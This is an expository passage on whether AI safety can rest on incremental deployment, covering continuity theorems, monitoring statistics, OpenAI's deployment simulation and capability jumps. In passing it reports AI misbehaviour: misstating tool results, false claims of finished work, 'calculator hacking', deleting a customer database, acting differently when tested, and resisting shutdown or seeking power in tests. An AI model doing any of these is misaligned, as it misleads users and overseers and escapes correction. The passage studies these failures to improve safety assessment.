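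Past observations are a poor guide to L because they give only a lower bound. In the earlier calculation, where the number of customers harmed jumped from 0 to 500, the steepest slope observed before the jump was zero, and an L of zero permits a step of any length. No finite L would have been large enough, because the harm jumps at a single point.

### Safe settings that no safe path reaches

Even with a correct L, some safe settings remain out of reach. A robot might be steady at a slow walk and at a run but fall over at every speed in between. SafeOpt, starting from the walk, will never certify the run. Sui and colleagues define the reachable set by applying the step rule repeatedly until it adds no new settings, and they note that no algorithm with equally imprecise measurements can certify any setting outside that set.

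The algorithm can also get stuck even when every setting along the path is safe. With a margin of 0.3 and an L of 2, it can certify settings up to 0.15 away, so it has to stop if the nearest untried setting is 0.2 away. AI developers often have few settings to choose from. For example, an assistant either has write access to a file or doesn't.

*GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to robots whose safe settings lie in separate regions. It first learns where the robot can operate safely, then uses that knowledge to try settings it cannot certify in advance, with a backup controller that takes over if the robot approaches an unsafe state. GoSafe therefore relies on detecting and reversing dangerous behavior where continuity cannot show that a setting is safe. This is reasonable when the backup can act before the robot hits the floor. The assistant that deleted a customer's database in under a minute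 left no time for such a backup to act.

### Gradual domain adaptation

SafeOpt explores a fixed system, whereas in gradual domain adaptation the data shift over time and a model has to adapt. This is difficult because people label examples only at the start. After that, the model labels each new batch itself and trains on its own labels, a method called self-training.

The maker of the coding assistant could easily end up doing this. Suppose its staff label the first 5,000 logs as harmless or suspicious and train a monitor on them. Each later monitor learns from logs that the previous one labeled, because nobody has time to read them all. If the logs change slowly, each monitor might label the next batch well enough to train its successor, but the mistakes might also build up.

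Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested the method on a model that classified gender in American high-school portraits. A model trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was right 98% of the time on other photographs from that period, but only 75% of the time on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%, while self-training on photographs from the intervening decades in order raised it to 84%. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, accuracy was 33% with direct self-training and 88% with the gradual method.

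Their theorem explains when this works. Let ρ be the largest distance that any data point moves in one shift, and let 1/R be the margin that the model tries to keep between the data and its decision boundary. If ρ is less than 1/R, then

new error ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old error + best achievable error + sampling error,

where "error" is a score that also penalises examples too close to the boundary. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples in each batch. The theorem also assumes that the proportions of the two classes stay fixed and that some model of the same type would do well at every stage. If a single shift is larger than the margin, a model that was entirely right before can be entirely wrong afterwards, and its labels are then useless for training the next one.

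Even when every shift is small enough, the guarantee weakens quickly. If each shift is half the margin, the multiplier is 4. Starting from an error of 0.1%, the bound passes 100% after five shifts, even ignoring the other two terms, and so no longer guarantees anything. Halving the shifts doesn't help, because the multiplier only falls to 2.67 and covering the same distance now takes ten shifts, which raises the combined multiplier from about 1,000 to about 18,000. However small the shifts, the multiplier never drops below 2. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the error does grow exponentially, roughly doubling every two shifts, so the growth isn't only the result of a loose proof.

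Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, obtained a much gentler bound by working out how much error each shift can add, instead of how much it can multiply. Let T be the number of steps, Δ the average shift and *n* the number of examples at each step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the final error is at most about

initial error + TΔ + T/√*n* + 1/√(*n*T).

TΔ is the total length of the path, so detours reduce accuracy and the best intermediate stages lie on the shortest route. T/√*n* is the error added by learning again from a limited sample at every step. The last term falls as T grows, because more steps give the model more data overall.

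As the number of steps T increases, the second-to-last term grows and the last term shrinks, so there is a best number of steps. Suppose each step adds half a percentage point of error and the last term is 8/√T points. The two terms then add up to 8.5 points with one step, 6 with four, and 10 with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in experiments on four datasets, where the error fell and then rose as they increased T.

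The formula holds *n* fixed, but a developer that divides the same year into more releases gets fewer observations of each one, so extra steps may add more error than the formula implies. If the total number of examples is fixed, going from four steps to sixteen multiplies the sampling error term by eight instead of four.

Whether a step is small depends on how it is measured. In a second experiment with the digits, Kumar and colleagues replaced the slow rotation with a slowly changing mixture. At each of 20 stages, the share of fully rotated images rose by 5 percentage points. Each mixture was close to the previous one by a common statistical measure, but any image that changed turned by about 55 degrees at once. Gradual training reached 33.5% accuracy, hardly better than the 33.0% from skipping the intermediate stages. Sending a new software version to 1% of users, then 5%, then 20%, changes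 the mixture in the same way. It limits how many people a fault can hurt, but each user who receives the new version gets the whole change at once.

People can also remove accumulated error by labelling a fresh sample at a later stage, so that the next model learns from their labels instead of its predecessor's. The maker of the coding assistant could have staff label a few thousand recent logs before each release. This would cost money, but probably much less than discovering after eight releases that the monitor no longer detects a stolen password.

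### Performative prediction

In gradual domain adaptation, the data shift for reasons unconnected with the model, but a deployed model often causes the shift itself. For example, if a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this effect in machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They asked whether retraining could correct for it, since each new model trained on the latest data changes the data again.

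They measure the influence with a number ε. If two models differ by a distance of 1 in their parameters, the data that follow from deploying them differ by at most ε. This is a Lipschitz condition again, applied to people's response to the model instead of to safety. Two more numbers describe the loss, the score that training tries to minimise: γ is the least amount by which it curves upwards, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Their theorem states that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

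ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If γ is 1 and β is 2, the limit on ε is 0.5. With ε at 0.4, the multiplier is 0.8, and after ten rounds the distance is at most 11% of what it was. With ε at 0.6, the multiplier is 1.2 and the theorem does not guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues show that the limit cannot be raised, because in some cases at or above it, retraining never converges.

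The simplest failure occurs when the response to a prediction changes suddenly. Suppose an app predicts whether a bridge will be jammed, and drivers stay away whenever it predicts a jam. The bridge is then clear, so the retrained model predicts no jam, everyone drives onto the bridge, and the next model predicts a jam. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which the best prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The response jumps when the prediction crosses one half, so no finite ε bounds how fast it changes.

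Retraining can also settle on a stable model that is unsafe. A stable model predicts accurately in the conditions it helped to create. A bank that charges high rates across a poor district may see exactly the defaults its model predicted, so retraining will leave the model unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the best possible one when ε is small and the loss is well behaved, but "best" here means the lowest prediction loss, which need not include the harm to borrowers.

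The original theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) relaxes this assumption by letting people's responses depend on their current situation as well as on the model. For example, some groups learn how to satisfy a new classifier sooner than others.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argued that the influence of real models is often large, and that retraining can settle anyway. His main example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the promising ones more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. If part of the watch time depends on the video's quality regardless of the model, then however strong the positive feedback, training will converge if it penalizes large predictions heavily enough. The predictions then rank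 the videos correctly but get the number of minutes wrong. A correct ranking is enough for choosing videos, but not for checking an absolute limit such as one failure in 10,000.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining. Suppose that, without a penalty, the predicted watch time for a video goes from 10 minutes to 14 and then to 17.2. The second change is 0.8 times the first, so the feedback strength is 0.8. The part that doesn't depend on the model is 14 − 0.8 × 10, or 6 minutes, and the stable prediction is 6/(1 − 0.8), or 30 minutes. The platform could adopt that figure without further retraining. But the calculation assumes that nothing else changed. If a school holiday had added 0.8 minutes to the last figure, both changes would be 4, the estimated feedback would be 1, and the formula would imply that no stable prediction exists. Hardt acknowledges that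 the method fails when conditions vary over time, unless something is known about how they vary.

He applies the same approach to language models that train partly on text written by earlier models. If 90% of each new training set is machine-written and 10% is fresh human text, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model's output and the human text, so 22 rounds close about nine-tenths of the original gap. This result assumes unlimited data and perfect training. If the developer also keeps all the old machine-written text, the model still converges, but extremely slowly.

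### Measuring the constants for a general-purpose AI

None of these papers tries to estimate its constants for a general-purpose AI, and the prospects differ from one theorem to another.

SafeOpt needs L, and L depends on a measure of distance. For a robot, the distance between two settings might be in volts or degrees. The coding assistant has no agreed unit. The step that exposed the database password was tiny when counted in files. A company could choose a narrow scale, such as the length of an overnight session in hours, and plot the rate of weakened tests against it. The plot would be worth making, but it would give only a lower limit for L, and the theorem needs an upper limit.

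The quantities in gradual domain adaptation are the easiest to estimate. A company that keeps logs knows how many examples it has at each step, and it can convert requests into lists of numbers and compute how far this month's are from last month's. The distance depends on the conversion method. A method that mostly captures the subject of a request might place a hospital's thirty-year-old database code close to a modern program that also handles patients' records. The theorems cover models that sort examples into two classes, so they fit a monitor that marks logs as harmless or suspicious much better than the assistant.

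Applying the original performative prediction theorem requires knowing ε, β and γ. Large neural networks generally don't have the strongly convex loss that the theorem requires, so there is no suitable γ to measure. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes this condition by defining sensitivity differently, but a developer would still have to measure how strongly people respond to the model. Companies can give two versions to similar groups of users and compare the results, but this tests only one pair of models, and ε has to hold for every pair, including any that set off a cascade of people copying one another. Hardt's two-round method requires a stable environment, and Pachocki has warned that the environment around AI models is changing fast.

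The mathematics can still show a developer's assumptions. Suppose the maker of the coding assistant must keep the yearly chance of destroying a customer's data below one in 10,000, and it estimates from its evidence that the chance is now one in 50,000. If it adds write access and says the assistant will stay within the limit, it is claiming that write access raises the chance less than fivefold. No theorem supports that figure, but a reviewer can ask the company what it is based on.

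## What earlier deployments show about the next one

The company would probably base its figure on the assistant's record, and conclude that the chance of it destroying somebody's data is small because it has handled a great many requests without ever doing so. A clean record puts an upper limit on that chance, but the limit is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and one failure makes another no more likely. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20, or about 2.996. With 95% confidence, then,

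*p* ≤ 3/*n*, approximately.

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be three in a million after a million conversations without a failure. From that record alone, the developer can't tell whether expanding to a hundred million conversations would produce about 300 failures or none, even if the failure rate stays the same.

Developers can also use the rule in reverse to work out how many conversations they need to sample. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

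The coding assistant was allowed at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of destroying a customer's data. If each of its 20,000 programmers counts as a customer, six months without a disaster amount to 10,000 customer-years. From this record alone, the company can conclude only that the chance is below three in 10,000, three times the permitted level. To support its estimate of one in 50,000, it would need 150,000 customer-years without a disaster, which would take seven and a half years with its present number of users. Most of its confidence has to come from other evidence, such as laboratory tests or its engineers' judgement.

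Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the assumption that each use is independent. A million similar requests can be much weaker evidence than a million independent trials. If a popular software library changes overnight, for example, thousands of programmers may run into the same fault the next morning.

### Very high reliability

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out the consequences for the most demanding uses. They started from a rule for airliners that allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

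They asked what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a test without failures. If the software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

One way to estimate the chance that a system will keep running without failure is to divide the length of its failure-free record by the combined length of that record and the future period. By this formula, the system has an even chance of lasting as long again. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours therefore requires a billion-hour test, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. Similarly, a million clean conversations give only about a 1% chance that the next hundred million will also be clean.

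A developer can start with more confidence than that if it has a reason to, possibly that its earlier products were safe. If *n* products in a row have met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini give the next one a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of meeting it, again for someone with no prior opinion. After ten safe releases, the eleventh therefore has a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe.

That calculation assumes that the new product belongs in the same group as the old ones, which is the small-step premise again. Engineers generally believe that novelty adds risk, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. They asked, for example, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building one that passes the pilot's commands to the wings by computer, and nobody could say. The degree of similarity matters because a clean record can mislead badly.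 In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself within a minute of launch because of guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4, which flew a different path.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered an approach very close to incremental deployment. In conventional engineering, they wrote, a manufacturer might improve a product in small steps, leave each version in use long enough to build a convincing record, and so progress from ordinary to very high reliability. But this works only if the parts interact in simple ways that the engineers understand. Even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the strain to another that wasn't designed for it.

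They thought software was a worse case, and wrote that "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software". An engineer can load a bridge with twice its normal traffic and infer that it is safe under normal traffic. Programs have no equivalent test, because they fail when particular events happen to coincide. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Each update therefore in effect discards some of the evidence from earlier use, and people have to run the repaired program for a long time without failure before they can trust it as much as the old one.

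In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but relying on those tests meant trusting the simulator. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could prove, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

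### Building confidence in stages

American drivers have roughly one fatality per hundred million miles, so by the rule of three, a manufacturer of self-driving cars would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its car is at least as safe. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, proposed that the manufacturer estimate the chance of getting through the next stretch of driving without an accident, a more modest goal than proving that the accident rate is low enough for the car's whole life. If the chance is high enough, the manufacturer drives that stretch and then uses the longer record to justify another.

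The method needs some confidence at the start. Suppose the manufacturer's inspections and tests justify 90% confidence that the design has no dangerous fault. Among 100 such manufacturers, 90 would have sound cars and ten would have faulty ones. Faults that often cause accidents would probably have done so during the trial, and extremely rare ones will probably stay hidden for a long time. The most worrying faults lie in between, and Bishop and colleagues assume that the ten faulty cars have the worst of these. About seven of the ten then survive the trial, which leaves 97 manufacturers with clean records. Over a further stretch five times as long as the trial, nearly six of the seven have an accident. A manufacturer with a clean record therefore has about a 94% chance of getting through that stretch too.

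The result depends heavily on the starting confidence. For a 95% chance of avoiding accidents over a period as long as the trial, the manufacturer has to start out 82% confident that the design is free of faults. If it starts out only 50% confident, the 95% chance covers a period only a fifth as long as the trial. Such confidence has sometimes been badly misplaced. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software, which was expensive and carefully checked, had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

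The stretch is also measured in use rather than time. The first 200 users of the coding assistant had three months without an incident. Five times that much use would take the same 200 people 15 months, but 20,000 people would reach it in about four and a half days. If the number of users grows steadily from zero, the company can look ahead for about 1.45 times the time elapsed. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer quadruples production after five years, and the period it can vouch for drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three more years to recover. A developer could use such calculations to decide how fast to admit new users, which seems much better than expanding a hundredfold because the pilot went well.

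The calculations hold only if neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues concede that frequently updated cars don't meet this condition, unless the maker can show convincingly that no update made the car less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that carries a safe record over to a changed vehicle, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. An AI developer releasing a new model can't assume this, because it is the main thing the safety case has to establish. So the method suits a step that only adds similar users, but helps little with a new model or a new permission.

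### How quickly monitoring notices a change

A developer that can't prove in advance that a step is safe may still hope to notice quickly if it isn't. A standard tool for this is the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

The test keeps a running score. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 normally fails, and the developer wants to know if the rate doubles. Each failure adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score, because a failure is twice as likely at the doubled rate. Each clean conversation subtracts 0.0001, because clean conversations are slightly less likely at that rate. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of clean conversations can't offset later failures. At the normal rate, 10,000 conversations add 0.69 on average and subtract 1, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the doubled rate, they add 1.39 on average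 and subtract 1, so the score climbs until it passes a threshold and sets off an alarm.

The developer chooses the threshold based on how many false alarms its staff will tolerate. A threshold of about 3.3 gives an average of one false alarm per million conversations. The table shows how long the test takes on average at that threshold if the developer tunes it to the size of the rise.

| Failures per 10,000 conversations | Conversations until the alarm | Extra failures by then |
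|---|---|---|
| 1 rising to 1.1 | 550,000 | 5 or 6 |
| 1 rising to 2 | 67,000 | 7 |
| 1 rising to 10 | 4,000 | 4 |

A common shortcut is to divide the logarithm of a million by the average evidence in each conversation. This gives much longer delays, about 360,000 conversations for the doubling and 10,000 for the tenfold rise, but it is accurate only when false alarms are more than a thousand times rarer than they are here.

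Small changes take far longer to detect than large ones. An alarm takes more than half as long to go off after a rise of one tenth as it does with no rise at all, so it would be weak evidence of a rise. This is a problem for incremental deployment, which is supposed to produce small changes. But small changes also do less harm while they last, which roughly offsets the delay. In all three cases, the developer notices after about half a dozen extra failures.

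Whether it is acceptable to detect a higher failure rate only after several extra failures depends on how much harm each one does. Seven bad edits are trivial for the maker of a coding assistant, but deleting seven hospital databases would not be. Having more users shortens the time to detection without reducing the number of failures. The company would notice a doubling of the failure rate in about a week with 10,000 suggestions a day, or in under two hours with a million a day, but seven extra failures would occur first in both cases.

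Real monitoring is slower because it misses some failures. If the monitor recognises only one failure in ten, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 245,000 conversations, during which about 25 extra failures happen. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. OpenAI had no specific test for excessive flattery when it released a version of GPT-4o in 2025, which it withdrew within days.

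The test also needs a steady normal rate, and real rates fluctuate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked the weekly rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The typical rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next, although for the rates that moved most, the change of model mattered more. OpenAI had adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, a monitor set to detect a doubling would often have raised the alarm over ordinary fluctuations unless its operators made it less sensitive.

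### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Waiting for users to run into failures is an expensive way to learn about a new model. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to estimate its failure rates before release with a method called Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing details that could identify users.
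2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. An AI grader counts the known kinds, and its counts become the forecasts.
5. After the release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, so that the researchers can check their forecasts.

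The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task.

Most of the forecasts were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test. The researchers registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The results therefore couldn't have influenced the forecasts, although the final ones came after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider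 audience, calls them simply "pre-registered".

Across all the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. A forecast of ten cases per 100,000 replies would typically mean that the true figure was about 15 or about seven. The method also correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, were right for seven of the 13.

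Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were remarkably close and others were poor. These are cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

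The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model does sums with its web browser while behaving as though it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, checked whether the rates matched, and traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the separate software they used to run the model, which they have since fixed.

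The researchers also compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same. This forecast, the simplest form of the continuity assumption, did about as well. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but was no better on the overall score the researchers had chosen in advance. Its advantage appeared among the behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for eight of 11.

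These figures are some of the best direct evidence on whether behaviour changes gradually from one model to the next. Sixteen of the 20 rates stayed within a factor of three of their old values, which supports the continuity assumption for common misbehaviour and an ordinary release. But the rate of false statements about tools tripled in one release, and extremist content, though still very rare, rose about fivefold. A company that claims its next model will raise some risk less than fivefold could reasonably cite figures like these. It would still have to explain why a harm not yet seen should follow the same pattern as harms that occur every day.

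### Recognising a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, and they may behave better if they think someone is checking. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, because real people wrote the prompts. When asked to pick out the tests, GPT-5.2 picked 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of each conventional set of tests. Thoughts about how people were overseeing it appeared in the model's written reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% to 76% of conventional tests for misaligned behaviour.

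Replaying earlier conversations with a new model improves on conventional tests, but it doesn't address a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. A replayed conversation gives the new model only the opportunities that the old one had.

Replaying is harder when the model can act as well as talk. If the maker of the coding assistant replayed last month's sessions on its customers' live systems, the new version might delete a database during the safety test. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the files, databases and networks. They gave it a copy of the code from the time of the original session, records of how real tools had responded, and read-only access to some live services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulator had none of these aids, the third model mistook the simulated session for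 the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of them, the rate was 49.5%, close to chance. The test used coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, which suggests that the method could also help with internal deployment.

### What replaying cannot cover

The method's most serious gap is in detecting rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviours rarer than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, the developer would need to simulate 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it. The harms that matter most in a safety case are likely to be at least this rare. The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour has also had little testing. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that was the only new kind the researchers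 knew of from that period, and it was fairly common.

New uses leave a different kind of gap, because there are no records of them to replay. Before the coding assistant's first night of unsupervised work, its maker has only records of daytime sessions in which a programmer checked each edit. Williams and colleagues accept this limit and warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in a model's capabilities or access. Their method also replays only one reply at a time. They found little benefit from simulating more turns of a chat, but a night's work may involve hundreds of actions, each depending on the ones before.

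Deployment Simulation is therefore most useful when the model changes and its use stays the same. In many of the coding assistant's steps, the same model was given more freedom. For those steps, the company could test the new permission on copies of customers' systems, but it would have to guess what customers would ask for.

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data to 2.44 with WildChat. Comparisons using WildChat identified the better of two models about 64% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors with WildChat were largest for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which use tools and work in many steps. Those errors were about 37 times as large as for the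 other kinds. Outside auditors would therefore have the most difficulty checking agents, the systems that can do the most damage.

### Forecasting rare failures

The rule of three treats every clean conversation alike, whether or not the model came close to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that gets a harmless answer once can get a harmful one another time. To get more information from each conversation, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, even when the model had never given one. They then examined how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

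They found that if Q(*n*) is the probability for the worst of *n* requests, −ln Q(*n*) tends to shrink by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests to the coding assistant has a one in a million chance of making it delete a customer's files, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Then −ln Q(*n*) has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it shrinks by a third again at each step, the worst of 10,000 requests has a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A pilot with 1,000 requests would almost certainly show no deleted files, but its data would already indicate the higher risk in a larger deployment.

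Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest values in the test so that they follow a straight line, then fit that line and extend it to larger numbers of requests. They tried this on several versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low, which is usually the worse error for safety, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

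They also tested whether unusual instructions from a business customer could lead a model to seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the model was only answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently when doing real work.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety case, though it is much better than no estimate. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular model can receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale, but checking would have required millions or billions of requests, more than they could run. The method also depends on the ten worst requests in a small sample, so a different sample can give a noticeably different line.

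Like the rule of three, the forecast assumes that future requests come from the same source as past ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when this assumption fails. They point out that attackers adjust their requests to whatever works, and that people find new uses for a model as it becomes more capable. They suggest that developers could keep updating the forecast during deployment, using the highest probability seen so far to estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. For a failure as serious as a deleted database, this would be a considerable advantage over the cumulative-sum test, which can't raise an alarm until some failures have already happened.

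## Sudden jumps in AI capability

Replayed conversations and forecasts of rare failures are useful only if the next system resembles the last one. A capability jump is a gain in ability much larger than expected from the growth in computing power, data and research effort, and it would make the next system unlike the last. The threat to a step-by-step safety argument depends on how often jumps happen and how big they are.

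### How often technologies jump

Other technologies offer a rough starting estimate of how often sudden jumps happen. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, collected inventions that looked sudden, such as the cotton gin, found a measure of progress for each, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, and calculated how many years early each new record had arrived. For example, suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

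*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 14 large and robust jumps across 38 trends. Ten events caused these jumps, and 12 of the trends (32%) contained at least one. The atomic bomb may be the most extreme case. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

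AI Impacts chose trends that it expected to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper limit for technology in general. The rate per year is far lower, about one large, robust jump per trend in a thousand years. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. Its author guessed that about a third of those, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. AI Impacts' list includes two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years' progress.

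These figures are good evidence against expecting a century of progress overnight, but much smaller jumps could defeat a safety case. AI Impacts ignored jumps worth less than ten years of progress. If the maker of the coding assistant releases a model every six months, a nine-year jump would equal 18 releases' worth of progress, and it would not have appeared in the study.

Some of the historical jumps came from steady progress that hadn't yet shown up in the records. Aeroplanes got faster and flew farther every year after 1903, but they couldn't compete with ocean liners until they could cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first plane to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because limited range had kept years of improvement in speed from counting towards it. Grace thinks someone following the speed of rockets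 could plausibly have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew.

### Whether AI is like other technologies

AI may be more prone to sudden jumps in capability than technologies such as bridges and cotton gins. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that it is. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple insight, so that whoever finds it gets most of the benefit immediately. The group replied that people have discovered many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. Another argument is that a company with one human-level system can quickly run a million copies. But all software can be copied quickly, and the copies usually replace a slightly worse program that was already just as widespread.

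A third argument is that AI skills are uneven. A machine must be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts, such as noticing bicycles. The group answered that people can usually adopt a new technology piece by piece and cover for its weaknesses themselves. It found none of the arguments convincing but considered the question open.

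Shah and colleagues give another reason to expect smooth progress. Thousands of researchers now work on AI, dividing the work into many smaller problems. If all of these have to be solved, a breakthrough on one won't speed overall progress until the others are solved. If different solutions can replace one another, their separate gains tend to average out. This argument is reasonable for general ability but weaker for a single dangerous skill, which may depend on just one of those problems. Shah and colleagues also say that they would have to rethink their approach if a fundamentally different kind of AI replaced today's.

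### Emergent abilities

Evidence from language models seemed at first to show sudden jumps in capability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, while the version with 13 billion parameters did much better.

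In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be to blame. Google later built PaLM without the major design changes they had proposed, and at 540 billion parameters it beat chance. GPT-3's developers knew their model as well as anyone, yet they didn't foresee that increasing scale would be enough. A safety case that relies on a model's inability to do something could go wrong in the same way.

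Critics soon argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If each token is independent, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero. The model had been improving steadily, but someone who saw only the right-hand column might think the ability appeared suddenly. According to Shah and colleagues, most of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, involved either this kind of scoring or multiple choice. Progress looked smoother when the scoring gave partial credit. Longer tests also help, since with 10,000 questions the first model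 would get about 10 right and the second about 60.

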